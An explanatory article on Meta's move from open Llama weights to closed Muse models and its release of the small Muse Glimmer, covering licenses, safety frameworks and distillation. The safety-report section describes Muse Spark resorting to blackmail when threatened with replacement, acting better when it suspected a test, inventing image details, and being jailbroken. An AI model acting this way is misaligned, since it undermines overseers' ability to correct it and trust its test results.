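# Meta's policy of opening a weaker Muse model and keeping its strongest ones closed

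## Open weights and Meta's promises in the Llama years

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, the AI systems that answer questions and write text and code. On 12 October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It did not make either model available for download. Three days later it published a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, for anyone to download and run. Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on the policy: "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models."

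Two years earlier, Meta had released the weights of the largest language model it had trained, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, had urged the rest of the industry to do the same. Whether the October rule breaks a promise depends on what Meta had promised and on the meaning of some terms that all sides use loosely.

### The terms

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. Training sets the weights, and is the expensive part. Anyone who has a copy of the trained weights can run the model, and change it, without paying for the training again.

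An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that people could take Meta's earlier models for free, run them on their own equipment and modify them as they wished. However, the license that comes with the download may forbid some uses. An open-source model meets a stricter standard, under which anyone may use, study, change and share it. Llama, Meta's model family from 2023 to 2025, fell short of that standard because its license included a use policy and required the very largest companies to ask for permission. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, argues that a use policy of this kind also keeps Muse Spark Open from being open-source. Zuckerberg and much of the press use "open source" for both open-weight and open-source models, so his promises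 about open source are promises about weights.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or through a paid interface, usually called an API, that lets their software send requests to the model. A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time. A trailing model is weaker than its developer's best.

Many recent models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token (a word or a piece of one), so their size is best described by two numbers. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The total determines how much memory a computer needs, since all the weights must be available, while the active number largely determines how fast the model runs. This is why Meta can offer the model for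 use on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which together can hold all the weights and need to read only a small share of them for each token.

*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a cheap way to transfer ability from a large model to a small one, and the stronger model can be the developer's own or a rival's.

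Developers and journalists often compare models using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that an independent testing company calculates from many benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks. The index combined ten benchmarks in April 2026, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The testing company changes the mix from time to time, so scores from different years are not reliably comparable.

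### What a download gives, and why nobody can take it back

Someone who pays for a closed model sends each request to the developer's computers. The developer can read the request, refuse it, raise the price, or replace the model. Developers don't have this control over people who run the weights on their own computers. A hospital can run the model inside its own building, so that patient records never leave. An engineer can train it further on a company's documents (fine-tuning) and access parts of the model that no API exposes. A firm that has built a product on one version can keep using that version for as long as it likes.

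Running an open-weight model may still be hard. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight of the leading AI chips of 2024 could hold. Many users therefore rent open-weight models from hosting companies. They give up some privacy, but unlike customers of a closed model, they can switch hosts.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it outside the developer's control. With a closed model, the developer can filter requests and responses, watch for suspicious use, suspend accounts and fix faults quickly. Once the weights are released, the only protection left is the model's safety training, which others can remove with further training. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues did this for less than $200 to a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model kept its general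 abilities. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because people would run it without the company's own guardrails. This makes misuse harder, but Meta still can't apply its filters to copies that other people run.

A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. It can delete the files it hosts and stop licensing new users, and law-abiding companies may then stop using the model, but other people keep their copies and any modified versions. Meta learned this with the first Llama model, which it offered in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted the files on a public message board, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. Because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release, caution has some advantage when the risks are unclear. Waiting does, however, deprive people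 who would have used the model in the meantime.

### Llama 3.1 and the letter of July 2024

Meta nevertheless went further than any other large American developer. It published Llama 2 in July 2023 with permission for commercial use, and on 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters, all active for every token. Meta had trained this model on more than 15 trillion tokens with more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The test results it published put the model close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best models OpenAI and Anthropic then sold. Meta's frontier model was open at that time, and its own assistant ran on nothing stronger. People have since compared Meta's later releases with this one.

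With the release, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In a passage reprinted in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In a companion post quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), Meta said it was "committed to openly accessible AI" and called for open access to become the industry standard.

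The letter began with the benefits to developers. It said they could fine-tune and distill Llama for their own needs, keep sensitive data in-house, and run the 405-billion-parameter model for roughly half the cost of GPT-4o. They would also not depend on a supplier that might change the model or its terms.

Zuckerberg also argued that opening Llama served Meta's own interests. Meta had spent years building apps for phones under Apple's rules, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He argued that an open model that others improved and built tools around would protect Meta from that. He expected the field to stay competitive, so giving away any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. He also wrote that opening Llama would not cost Meta revenue, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model."

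This last point matters a great deal, and it depends on Meta's finances in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money largely by charging for their models, so an equally good free one takes customers from them. Meta made its money from advertising. The argument holds as long as that stays true and Meta's best model wouldn't help a rival much. If Meta began to sell access, or pulled well ahead, the same reasoning would start to favor keeping the weights closed.

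On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He thought openness would help prevent accidents because many outsiders could examine the model and find its faults. On misuse, he argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their far greater computing power to check individuals and small groups who meant harm. He also argued that rival states would steal closed models anyway, so closing American ones would mostly deprive everybody else. These arguments favor openness in general and set no obvious limit on it. The argument about misuse is the weakest because it assumes that defense scales with computing power. That seems plausible for finding flaws in software, for example, but much less so for a biological weapon, where a single success by a small group could do the damage.

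### The conditions

In April 2024, three months before the letter, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing every model it made. He was strongly inclined to open them, but said Meta would not do so if there was a qualitative change in what a model could do and Meta judged it irresponsible to release. In January he had told The Verge that Meta would lean toward open source for as long as that made sense and was safe. Meta had already acted on this position outside its language models. In June 2023 it described Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, but withheld both the model and the code because of the risk of misuse.

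In February 2025 the reservation became a written policy, the Frontier AI Framework. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then identified the abilities an attacker would need from a model to cause them. It sorted models by how much they would help an attacker. If a model would significantly help but would not by itself make an attack possible, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. For a model at the highest level, critical risk, Meta promised in version 1.1 of the framework to "stop development" if it could not mitigate the danger.

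The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's concession that some models might be too dangerous to release, calling it refreshing from a company that had campaigned so hard for open models. It also noted that Meta wrote the framework partly because it had pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to define which risks it would find intolerable. The center criticized the framework for omissions and ambiguities.

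Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, that is, by what the model adds to the means an attacker already has. A model that only matches what others have published adds little by that measure, even if it is quite capable. Applied strictly, the framework would leave Meta free to open models that trail the field, and would most restrict the first model to reach some new and dangerous ability. It did not require Meta to open anything. A later version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, lists five ways to deploy a model, including open release, closed release and purely internal use, for Meta to consider before it builds the model.

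### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and released the weights of two models that day. Scout had 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, each with 17 billion active. A third model, Behemoth, was to have nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active. Meta said that it was still training Behemoth but had already distilled Maverick from it. A year and a half before Muse Wonder, Meta had thus released smaller models while keeping its strongest one inside the company, though at the time this looked like it would last only weeks or months.

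The two open models were poorly received. Two complaints circulated together in the days after the release, and the evidence for them differs considerably. One was that Meta had trained the models on the answers to the tests. A Meta executive flatly denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The charge remains an allegation, and *Life After Llama* still attributes it to critics.

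The other complaint proved correct. On LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Meta had entered a special version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, and advertised its second-place ranking. The version people could download was a different model, which ranked far lower when the site tested it. Kahn writes that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Open weights let outsiders catch the discrepancy, because they had the released model itself. With a closed model, they would have had to take Meta's word for which version they were using.

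Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough over its predecessors. In July, The New York Times reported that senior members of Meta's new AI lab, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed.

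Both accounts attribute the trouble to performance. Neither suggests that Behemoth had crossed a threshold in the framework or that anyone thought it too dangerous to publish. Zuckerberg's stated condition for closing a model was a leap in ability, but Behemoth, which Meta announced and then withheld, appears to have disappointed its developers.

### A new lab and a more careful letter

By then Meta had rebuilt its AI organization. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Wang, Scale's cofounder and chief executive, as Meta's first chief AI officer. At the end of the month Zuckerberg put the company's AI teams, including the makers of Llama, under Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organization led by Wang. "Superintelligence" here means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work.

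Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces the lab to one phone call between Zuckerberg and Wang, and Wang has said that the Scale deal followed within five or six weeks. The two also recruited staff, offering pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. According to Witman, Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Spending on this scale weakens the 2024 argument about Meta's business model without refuting it, because a company can more easily give away a model when it can treat the cost as modest insurance against dependence on rivals.

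On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg set out the lab's purpose in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a powerful AI of their own to use for their own ends, while others in the industry, he wrote, would direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work. He said the benefits should reach the world as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

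Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, immediately read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. That reading was fair, although Zuckerberg had already stated the same condition in interviews in early 2024. But in his formal letter that year, he argued for openness almost without reservation. In his formal letter of 2025, he included the caution and reduced the case for open source to a few words.

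He went further on a call with investors the same day. He said that his thinking had not particularly changed, that Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading ones. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta was weighing whether publishing those would mainly help competitors. This concern is commercial rather than about safety, and it is in tension with his 2024 letter, in which he argued that opening any given model would give away little.

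According to Fortune's later account, Meta turned away from open models after the Scale deal, and the order of events supports that. Wang more likely articulated a change that was already under way than caused it. Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) reports that he helped Zuckerberg with the memo on personal superintelligence, probably the July letter or an early version of it. But Zuckerberg had reserved the right to close a model more than a year before Wang arrived, and Llama 4 had also failed by then. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reception" for the Llama family among users and in independent rankings.

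### Promises and preferences

Meta made few outright promises about future models. It said it would release particular models, Llama 3.1 405B and then Scout and Maverick, and released them the day it announced them. It also declared a commitment to openly accessible AI, which any steady supply of decent open-weight models would satisfy. Neither of Zuckerberg's letters committed Meta to opening the strongest model of each generation, and in his 2024 interviews he expressly declined to make that commitment. The firmest written rules Meta adopted in these years, those in the Frontier AI Framework, set the conditions under which it must hold a model back.

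The rest was strongly stated preference. Zuckerberg thought open models were safer and better for both developers and Meta, and he wanted them to become the industry standard. A developer who read his July 2024 letter could reasonably conclude that the next large Llama would be open too. Zuckerberg had good reason to encourage that belief, because his plan depended on outsiders building around Meta's models. Many did, and they can keep the weights they downloaded whatever Meta decides later, but they had no claim to the next model.

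## Muse Spark launches without public weights (April to July 2026)

On 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, Meta launched its next language model, Muse Spark, but did not let anyone outside the company download it. Muse Spark was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs and Meta's first reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. It accepts text and images and can operate other software. Meta's public announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes it as "small and fast by design" and mentions larger models in development. In a technical post with the same main title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company reported that its rebuilt training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

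People could immediately use Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, and Meta began adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses in the following weeks. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, in a private preview. Kahn called this "even more proprietary" than the models that Meta's rivals let developers pay to use.

Muse Spark was good enough for its closure to matter. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it 52 points on the company's index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama* reports 57 each for Gemini and GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release, though without a reasoning step. Muse Spark did less well at long practical tasks. It scored 1,427 on a test of real-world work, against GPT-5.4's 1,676, and Meta admitted to gaps in coding and extended agent work. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse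 Spark is its first frontier model* adds that Anthropic had already set a higher standard with Mythos, so Meta was probably further from the frontier than the index suggested.

Artificial Analysis also described Muse Spark as the first Meta model without open weights. That is true of the large language models Meta had launched, but Meta had withheld Voicebox, its voice-imitation model, in 2023.

Meta and its leaders made slightly different statements about opening later models. The company wrote in its public announcement that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model." Wang spoke of "plans" to do so, The Decoder reported. Zuckerberg went furthest, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica. None of them gave a date or said how strong the open models would be. Neither of Meta's launch posts explained why the company kept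 Muse Spark's weights private.

### Wang's explanation in May

Wang gave a reason five weeks later in *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a conversation published by the podcast Core Memory on 13 May. The podcast billed it as the first time he had spoken about the model and his year at Meta. Wang said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open sourcing, citing biological, chemical and cyber risks, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer reliably oversee or stop.

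According to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang treated Muse Spark in the same interview as an appetizer for what was to come. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of opening future versions. If a small first model was too risky to publish, its larger successors would be riskier, unless Meta found better ways to protect the weights or other developers published equally capable models first.

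The day before the interview came out, Meta announced that it was bringing Muse Spark to its glasses and to more of its apps, "reaching billions of people". Meta's judgment that the model was safe enough to offer at that scale is compatible with its judgment that the model was too dangerous to release for download. How well the evidence supports each judgment depends on what Meta had tested.

### The safety report

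On launch day Meta also published its updated safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the policy covers open, API and closed releases and adds loss of control to the risks Meta must assess. Meta must test a model before and after adding safeguards. A model counts as "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of the listed catastrophic scenarios, and Meta may release it only if the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

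Meta published the results on 28 April in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. It rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with safeguards as part of its assistant, Meta AI. It also rated the model moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control, largely because the model's abilities in those areas were limited. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of ten simulated attacks on whole networks. Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same ratings to a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together.

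Wang's list therefore matches the areas the framework requires Meta to check, but Meta had found a high risk only in chemistry and biology. Its own report provides little support for including cyber risk on the list.

Loss of control is harder to judge, because Meta's rating depended partly on how people would use the model. In one test, Meta gave Muse Spark control of a fictional company's email, then threatened to replace the model or changed the company's goals to conflict with the model's. The model could protect its position only through harmful actions, such as blackmail. It took a harmful action in 47.7 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about half the time. The scenario is artificial. Meta pointed out that the model had no such powers in Meta AI at the time, but anyone with the weights could connect the model to an email account in an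 afternoon.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness of any model it had examined. In its written reasoning, the model often called a scenario an "alignment trap", sometimes named Apollo, and concluded that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Good behavior under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

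Meta then compared answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test with answers in which it did not. The model's behavior differed significantly on three evaluations. Meta reports this as three out of 20, although it made the comparison on only about ten of them. On all three, the model did better when its reasoning mentioned a test. For instance, it made up details of missing images in 14 percent of those answers and 32 percent of the others. Meta cautioned that other differences between the questions might explain the gap. It found almost no sign of test awareness on its evaluations of dangerous abilities, and concluded that the problem should not block the launch.

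This finding matters more for the risk of losing control of the model than for weapons risk. It casts doubt on tests of how the model behaves when acting on its own, whereas the chemical and biological rating depends on what the model can do. It is also a reason to keep some control over the model after release, in case it behaves worse in use than in testing.

### Refusals in a product and in a download

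According to the safety report, Meta AI refused 98 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and toxins. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4 percent, GPT-5.4 about 75 percent, and the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 21.2 and 13.3 percent. Meta AI also refused 99.4 percent of Meta's own questions about chemical weapons. Given these rates, someone could fairly ask why publishing the model's weights wouldn't be safe.

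Part of the answer is that Meta measured these rates on the whole Meta AI system, which includes the instructions and safeguards that Meta runs around the model. Meta also monitors users over time to catch persistent attempts at misuse. None of these protections would apply to someone who downloaded the weights. Meta tested the rival models through their APIs, without the extra protections in their makers' own apps, so the comparison favors Meta.

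Meta did not publish a BioTIER score for the model alone, but other results show that some of the caution users meet comes from the product built around it. The model alone refused 11 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI refused 17.6 percent in its Thinking mode and 30.3 percent in its default mode.

Meta's safety training built the rest of Muse Spark's caution into its weights. Anyone who downloaded the weights would get that caution too, but could remove it by fine-tuning, as researchers had done cheaply with Llama 2. Meta did not test how easily someone could do this to Muse Spark, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights." That was reasonable for a hosted assistant, but the refusal rates are therefore almost no evidence of how safe a public download would be.

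Meta did, however, test a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not been trained to refuse requests. This version is close to what a determined person with the weights might end up with. Meta gave it expert-written tasks about the practical obstacles to making and using chemical or biological weapons, and counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the available points. The model reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about carrying out an attack. Meta had also filtered Muse Spark's training data, a protection that fine-tuning does not simply remove, but the helpful-only version presumably learned from the same filtered data and still reached these scores.

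These results are the best support for Wang's position and also the best argument against it. An open-weight model that Meta did not name reached the "possibly enabling" level on 8 of the chemical tasks, 9 of the biological tasks and 12 of the tasks about carrying out an attack, so anyone could already download a model about as useful as Muse Spark for this purpose. Under the "uniquely enable" test in Meta's 2025 framework, that would have counted heavily in favor of release. The comparison is rough because there were few tasks, experts disagreed about how to score them, and Meta used the unnamed model to grade all the answers, including the model's own. Two other open-weight models did far worse, so this level of ability was not yet common among published models.

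Meta could therefore approve Muse Spark for its apps and refuse to publish the weights without contradicting itself. Its report does not show that publishing them would have been too dangerous. To show that, Meta would have had to try fine-tuning the model for misuse and compare the result with models people could already download. It had promised a further report if it deployed the model in a substantially different setting, and publishing the weights would surely have counted as one.

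### Muse Spark 1.1 and the paid API

Meta began selling access to its models on 9 July 2026, when it launched Muse Spark 1.1 and opened the Meta Model API to developers in the United States as a public preview. Quartz (2026) reports that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for one of its AI models. One of Zuckerberg's reasons for giving Llama away in 2024 had been that Meta did not sell access to models, which was no longer true.

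*Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) lists low prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta bills the model's reasoning as output, so a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, including reasoning, costs $2.10. Input that the system has recently processed and stored costs 15 cents per million tokens. New accounts came with $20 of free credit. The API also accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's request formats, so developers already using those formats could switch easily.

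Zuckerberg put the price at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models, according to Quartz. That is roughly right for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but not for its newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) estimates that the model cost about 26 cents for each task in its index. GPT-5.4 cost 89 cents and GPT-5.6 Luna cost 21 cents, and all three models scored 51.

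Version 1.1's score of 51 was eight points higher than the first Muse Spark's, which Artificial Analysis now put at 43, down from 52 in April. The original model also looked weaker against GPT-5.4 on the new figures, trailing it by eight points instead of the five at launch. The leaders were now Claude Fable 5, at 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta compared its model with older products from OpenAI and Anthropic and did not say how it did against their latest. Zuckerberg pitched strong models "at very low cost".

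An API gives outsiders more freedom than a chat app because developers can write their own instructions for the model and build it into agents that act without supervision. Meta therefore had to assess the model again. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards. The model now solved 92.9 percent of the Cybench puzzles, though it still almost never completed a simulated attack on a whole network. Wang's worry about cyber risk fits this version much better than the earlier one, since the April report hardly supported it. Meta was probably already working on version 1.1 when he spoke in May.

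Version 1.1 also did much better on safety tests. The rate of harmful actions in the fictional-company test fell from 47.7 to 1.1 percent, and the success rate of attempts to talk the model into breaking its rules fell from 25.2 to 0.5 percent. Meta ran these tests without the model's outer safeguards, so unlike April's refusal rates, the results measure behavior that would come with the weights. They don't show how much of that behavior would survive fine-tuning.

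### Reactions to the closure

The closure was a loss for many developers. Llama had made open weights common, and Meta was the large American company they had relied on to keep releasing them. A firm that wanted Meta's better model now had to send its data to Meta and use whichever version Meta was serving, and most firms had no access even on those terms until July.

Others cared more about using the model than owning a copy. De Paola and colleagues, writing for Meta, recalled the response to the April launch as "give us a way to build with it." Their post quotes four partners praising version 1.1. One, Saoud Rizwan, who runs the coding-tool company Cline, said its price made large coding jobs viable. Meta picked these quotations for a promotional page, and none mentions weights. But independent developers also liked the price, especially for stored input. Some who regretted the closure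 said they understood it and hoped Meta would reconsider.

Apart from safety, the defense of Meta is mostly about money. The Decoder called the launch a sharp break with the approach Meta had championed for years, but added that Meta's enormous spending on computers and staff had to start paying for itself at some point. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta as changing from the open alternative to OpenAI into a cheap and capable competitor. This defense has some merit, because low cost was one of the benefits Zuckerberg had claimed for Llama in his 2024 letter. A well-funded company that undercuts its rivals can give developers much of that saving without publishing the model's weights, and developers don't have to run a very large model themselves.

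It can't give them the rest of what he had promised in that letter, which was control over their data and freedom from a supplier who might change the terms. Meta could also raise its low price later. It has since extended the preview to more countries, and in August it promised to open the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark.

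## Muse Glimmer and the promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026)

That newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, first appeared on 5 August 2026 as a closed model. Meta launched it with Muse Code, a coding agent (a program that uses a model to write, run and repair software over many steps). According to Meta's launch text, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, the company trained the two together and used far more computing power on coding than before. The API price matched version 1.1's, but developers who let Meta use their data to improve its products could pay a lower "contributor" rate. At that rate, the example job that cost $2.10 with version 1.1 cost 14 cents.

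Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave the model 54 points, three more than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5 led with 61. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 57, so Meta's best model trailed one that anyone could download. (The testers soon raised Muse Spark 1.2 to 57 as well, apparently because they had rescaled the index: Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) also puts version 1.1 at 53 instead of 51.)

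*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta did not mention open source at the launch. Five days later, on 10 August, Meta promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The same day, it released a small open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on who should control advanced AI.

### A model for one graphics card

Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, all active for every token, according to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. It accepts text and images, and Meta built it to run agents on the owner's computer. At two bytes per weight it would need about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than a consumer graphics card has, so Meta also published compressed versions that store each weight in roughly four bits. The smaller version takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a card with 24. By Meta's measurements, this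 compression lowered the average score on 15 benchmarks by 1 percent. Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark* reports that users quickly got the model running on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

Meta released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that allows almost any use, including commercial use. These terms were freer than those of any Llama model. Patience notes that Meta dropped the Llama licenses' use policy, special rule for very large companies and conditions on redistribution. Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology association OpenUK, called Apache 2.0 a true open-source license but said the model was not fully open source because Meta had kept the training data and code private.

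Muse Glimmer was good for its size but far weaker than the model Meta kept closed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, and described the result as a "two-tier Meta lineup". Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open-weight language model, scored 14 on the same scale. Among models of similar size, Glimmer beat Google's Gemma 4 31B (30) but not Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B (38). It used tools well but did worse than Qwen on realistic office work. On a test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate was 82 percent, against Qwen's 49, meaning that it usually made up an answer when it did not know one.

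### Giving away the student and keeping the teacher

Meta made Glimmer by distillation, with Muse Spark as the "teacher" and the small model as the "student". At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for Glimmer has about 202,000 entries. Ordinary training shows the model only which token came next in a text, such as "flour" after "two cups of". The teacher's probabilities also show that "sugar" and "milk" were likely and "gravel" was not.

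According to Verdict, Meta used logit distillation in the first phase of Glimmer's training. In this method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Developers usually measure the mismatch with a sum over the vocabulary, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the teacher's probability for token x and q is the student's. Training reduces this sum, which is zero when the two agree. In the last phase Meta added on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities serve to correct them. This teaches the student to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes.

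Meta could distill Glimmer from Muse Spark without publishing anything about Spark's weights, and nobody can reconstruct those weights from Glimmer. Glimmer has only as much of Spark's ability as a model with 30 billion weights can learn. Meta was also better placed than anyone else to make a small model from Spark, because API customers generally see a model's text and few or none of the probabilities behind it. A company can repeat the process with each new closed model, and Meta had already done it in 2025, when it distilled Maverick from the unreleased Behemoth.

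Patience argues that giving Glimmer away cost Meta almost no revenue, since it was unlikely to sell much API access to a model of this size. He identifies two drawbacks. Rivals may use Glimmer to train their own models, which Meta's model card lists as an intended use. Meta also gets no data from copies that run on other people's computers. The contributor rate suggests that Meta values such data highly, since it was willing to give up more than 90 percent of its price to get it.

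Distillation also made the safety decision easier. In the model card, Meta says Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated every risk moderate or lower. It tested Glimmer on chemical and biological weapons and found it about level with other models of its size and below larger open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Meta concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to enable new threats.

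Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of the first Muse Spark. The inference is sound for cybersecurity, where a weaker model is normally less dangerous. It is less sound for loss of control, because Meta's April rating had relied partly on how little Muse Spark could do inside the Meta AI app, and Glimmer's users would connect it to their own files and accounts. None of this reasoning would apply to Muse Spark 1.2, which is stronger than the first Muse Spark.

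### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated control

Zuckerberg had published a shorter version of his argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, as *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). In the full essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he starts with the question of who will have access to superintelligence and what they will use it for. He argues that even a careful developer could not build a single AI that is good for everybody, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He thinks more time and better engineering would not solve this, because the conflict is between people. He would rely on a balance of power, in which many people and institutions with capable AI keep one another in check.

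He gives the example of a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, if only one person had superhuman hacking skills, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would find and repair the weak points. He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that many agents serving different people, and several leading labs with different values, could check any system that went wrong.

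The lawyer example works only if both sides have roughly equal help. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but he also plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer. The hacking example depends on defenders installing their fixes before attackers strike. He partly concedes this and proposes that labs lend engineers to the government and give it early access to partly trained models, so that it can secure critical systems before public release.

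He is less confident about biology. He writes that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He wants governments to control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He also says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear, but that would be too late for any weights already published.

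Most of the essay is about access to models, which people can have without the weights. Someone who uses a free agent from Meta has a powerful tool that Meta still controls. If billions of people depended on that agent, Meta would have a great deal of power. To address this, Zuckerberg proposes a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, agents that follow their users' goals within legal and safety limits, and more oversight by Meta's board. Open weights would address it more directly, since users could leave Meta and keep the model. He supports open source as a way to prevent centralization, but his argument does not require Meta to open any particular model.

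### Closed labs, China and distillation

Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario for human control would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", however responsible their reasons sound. He names no rival, but Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reads his attack on concentrated power as aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep their strongest models' weights private.

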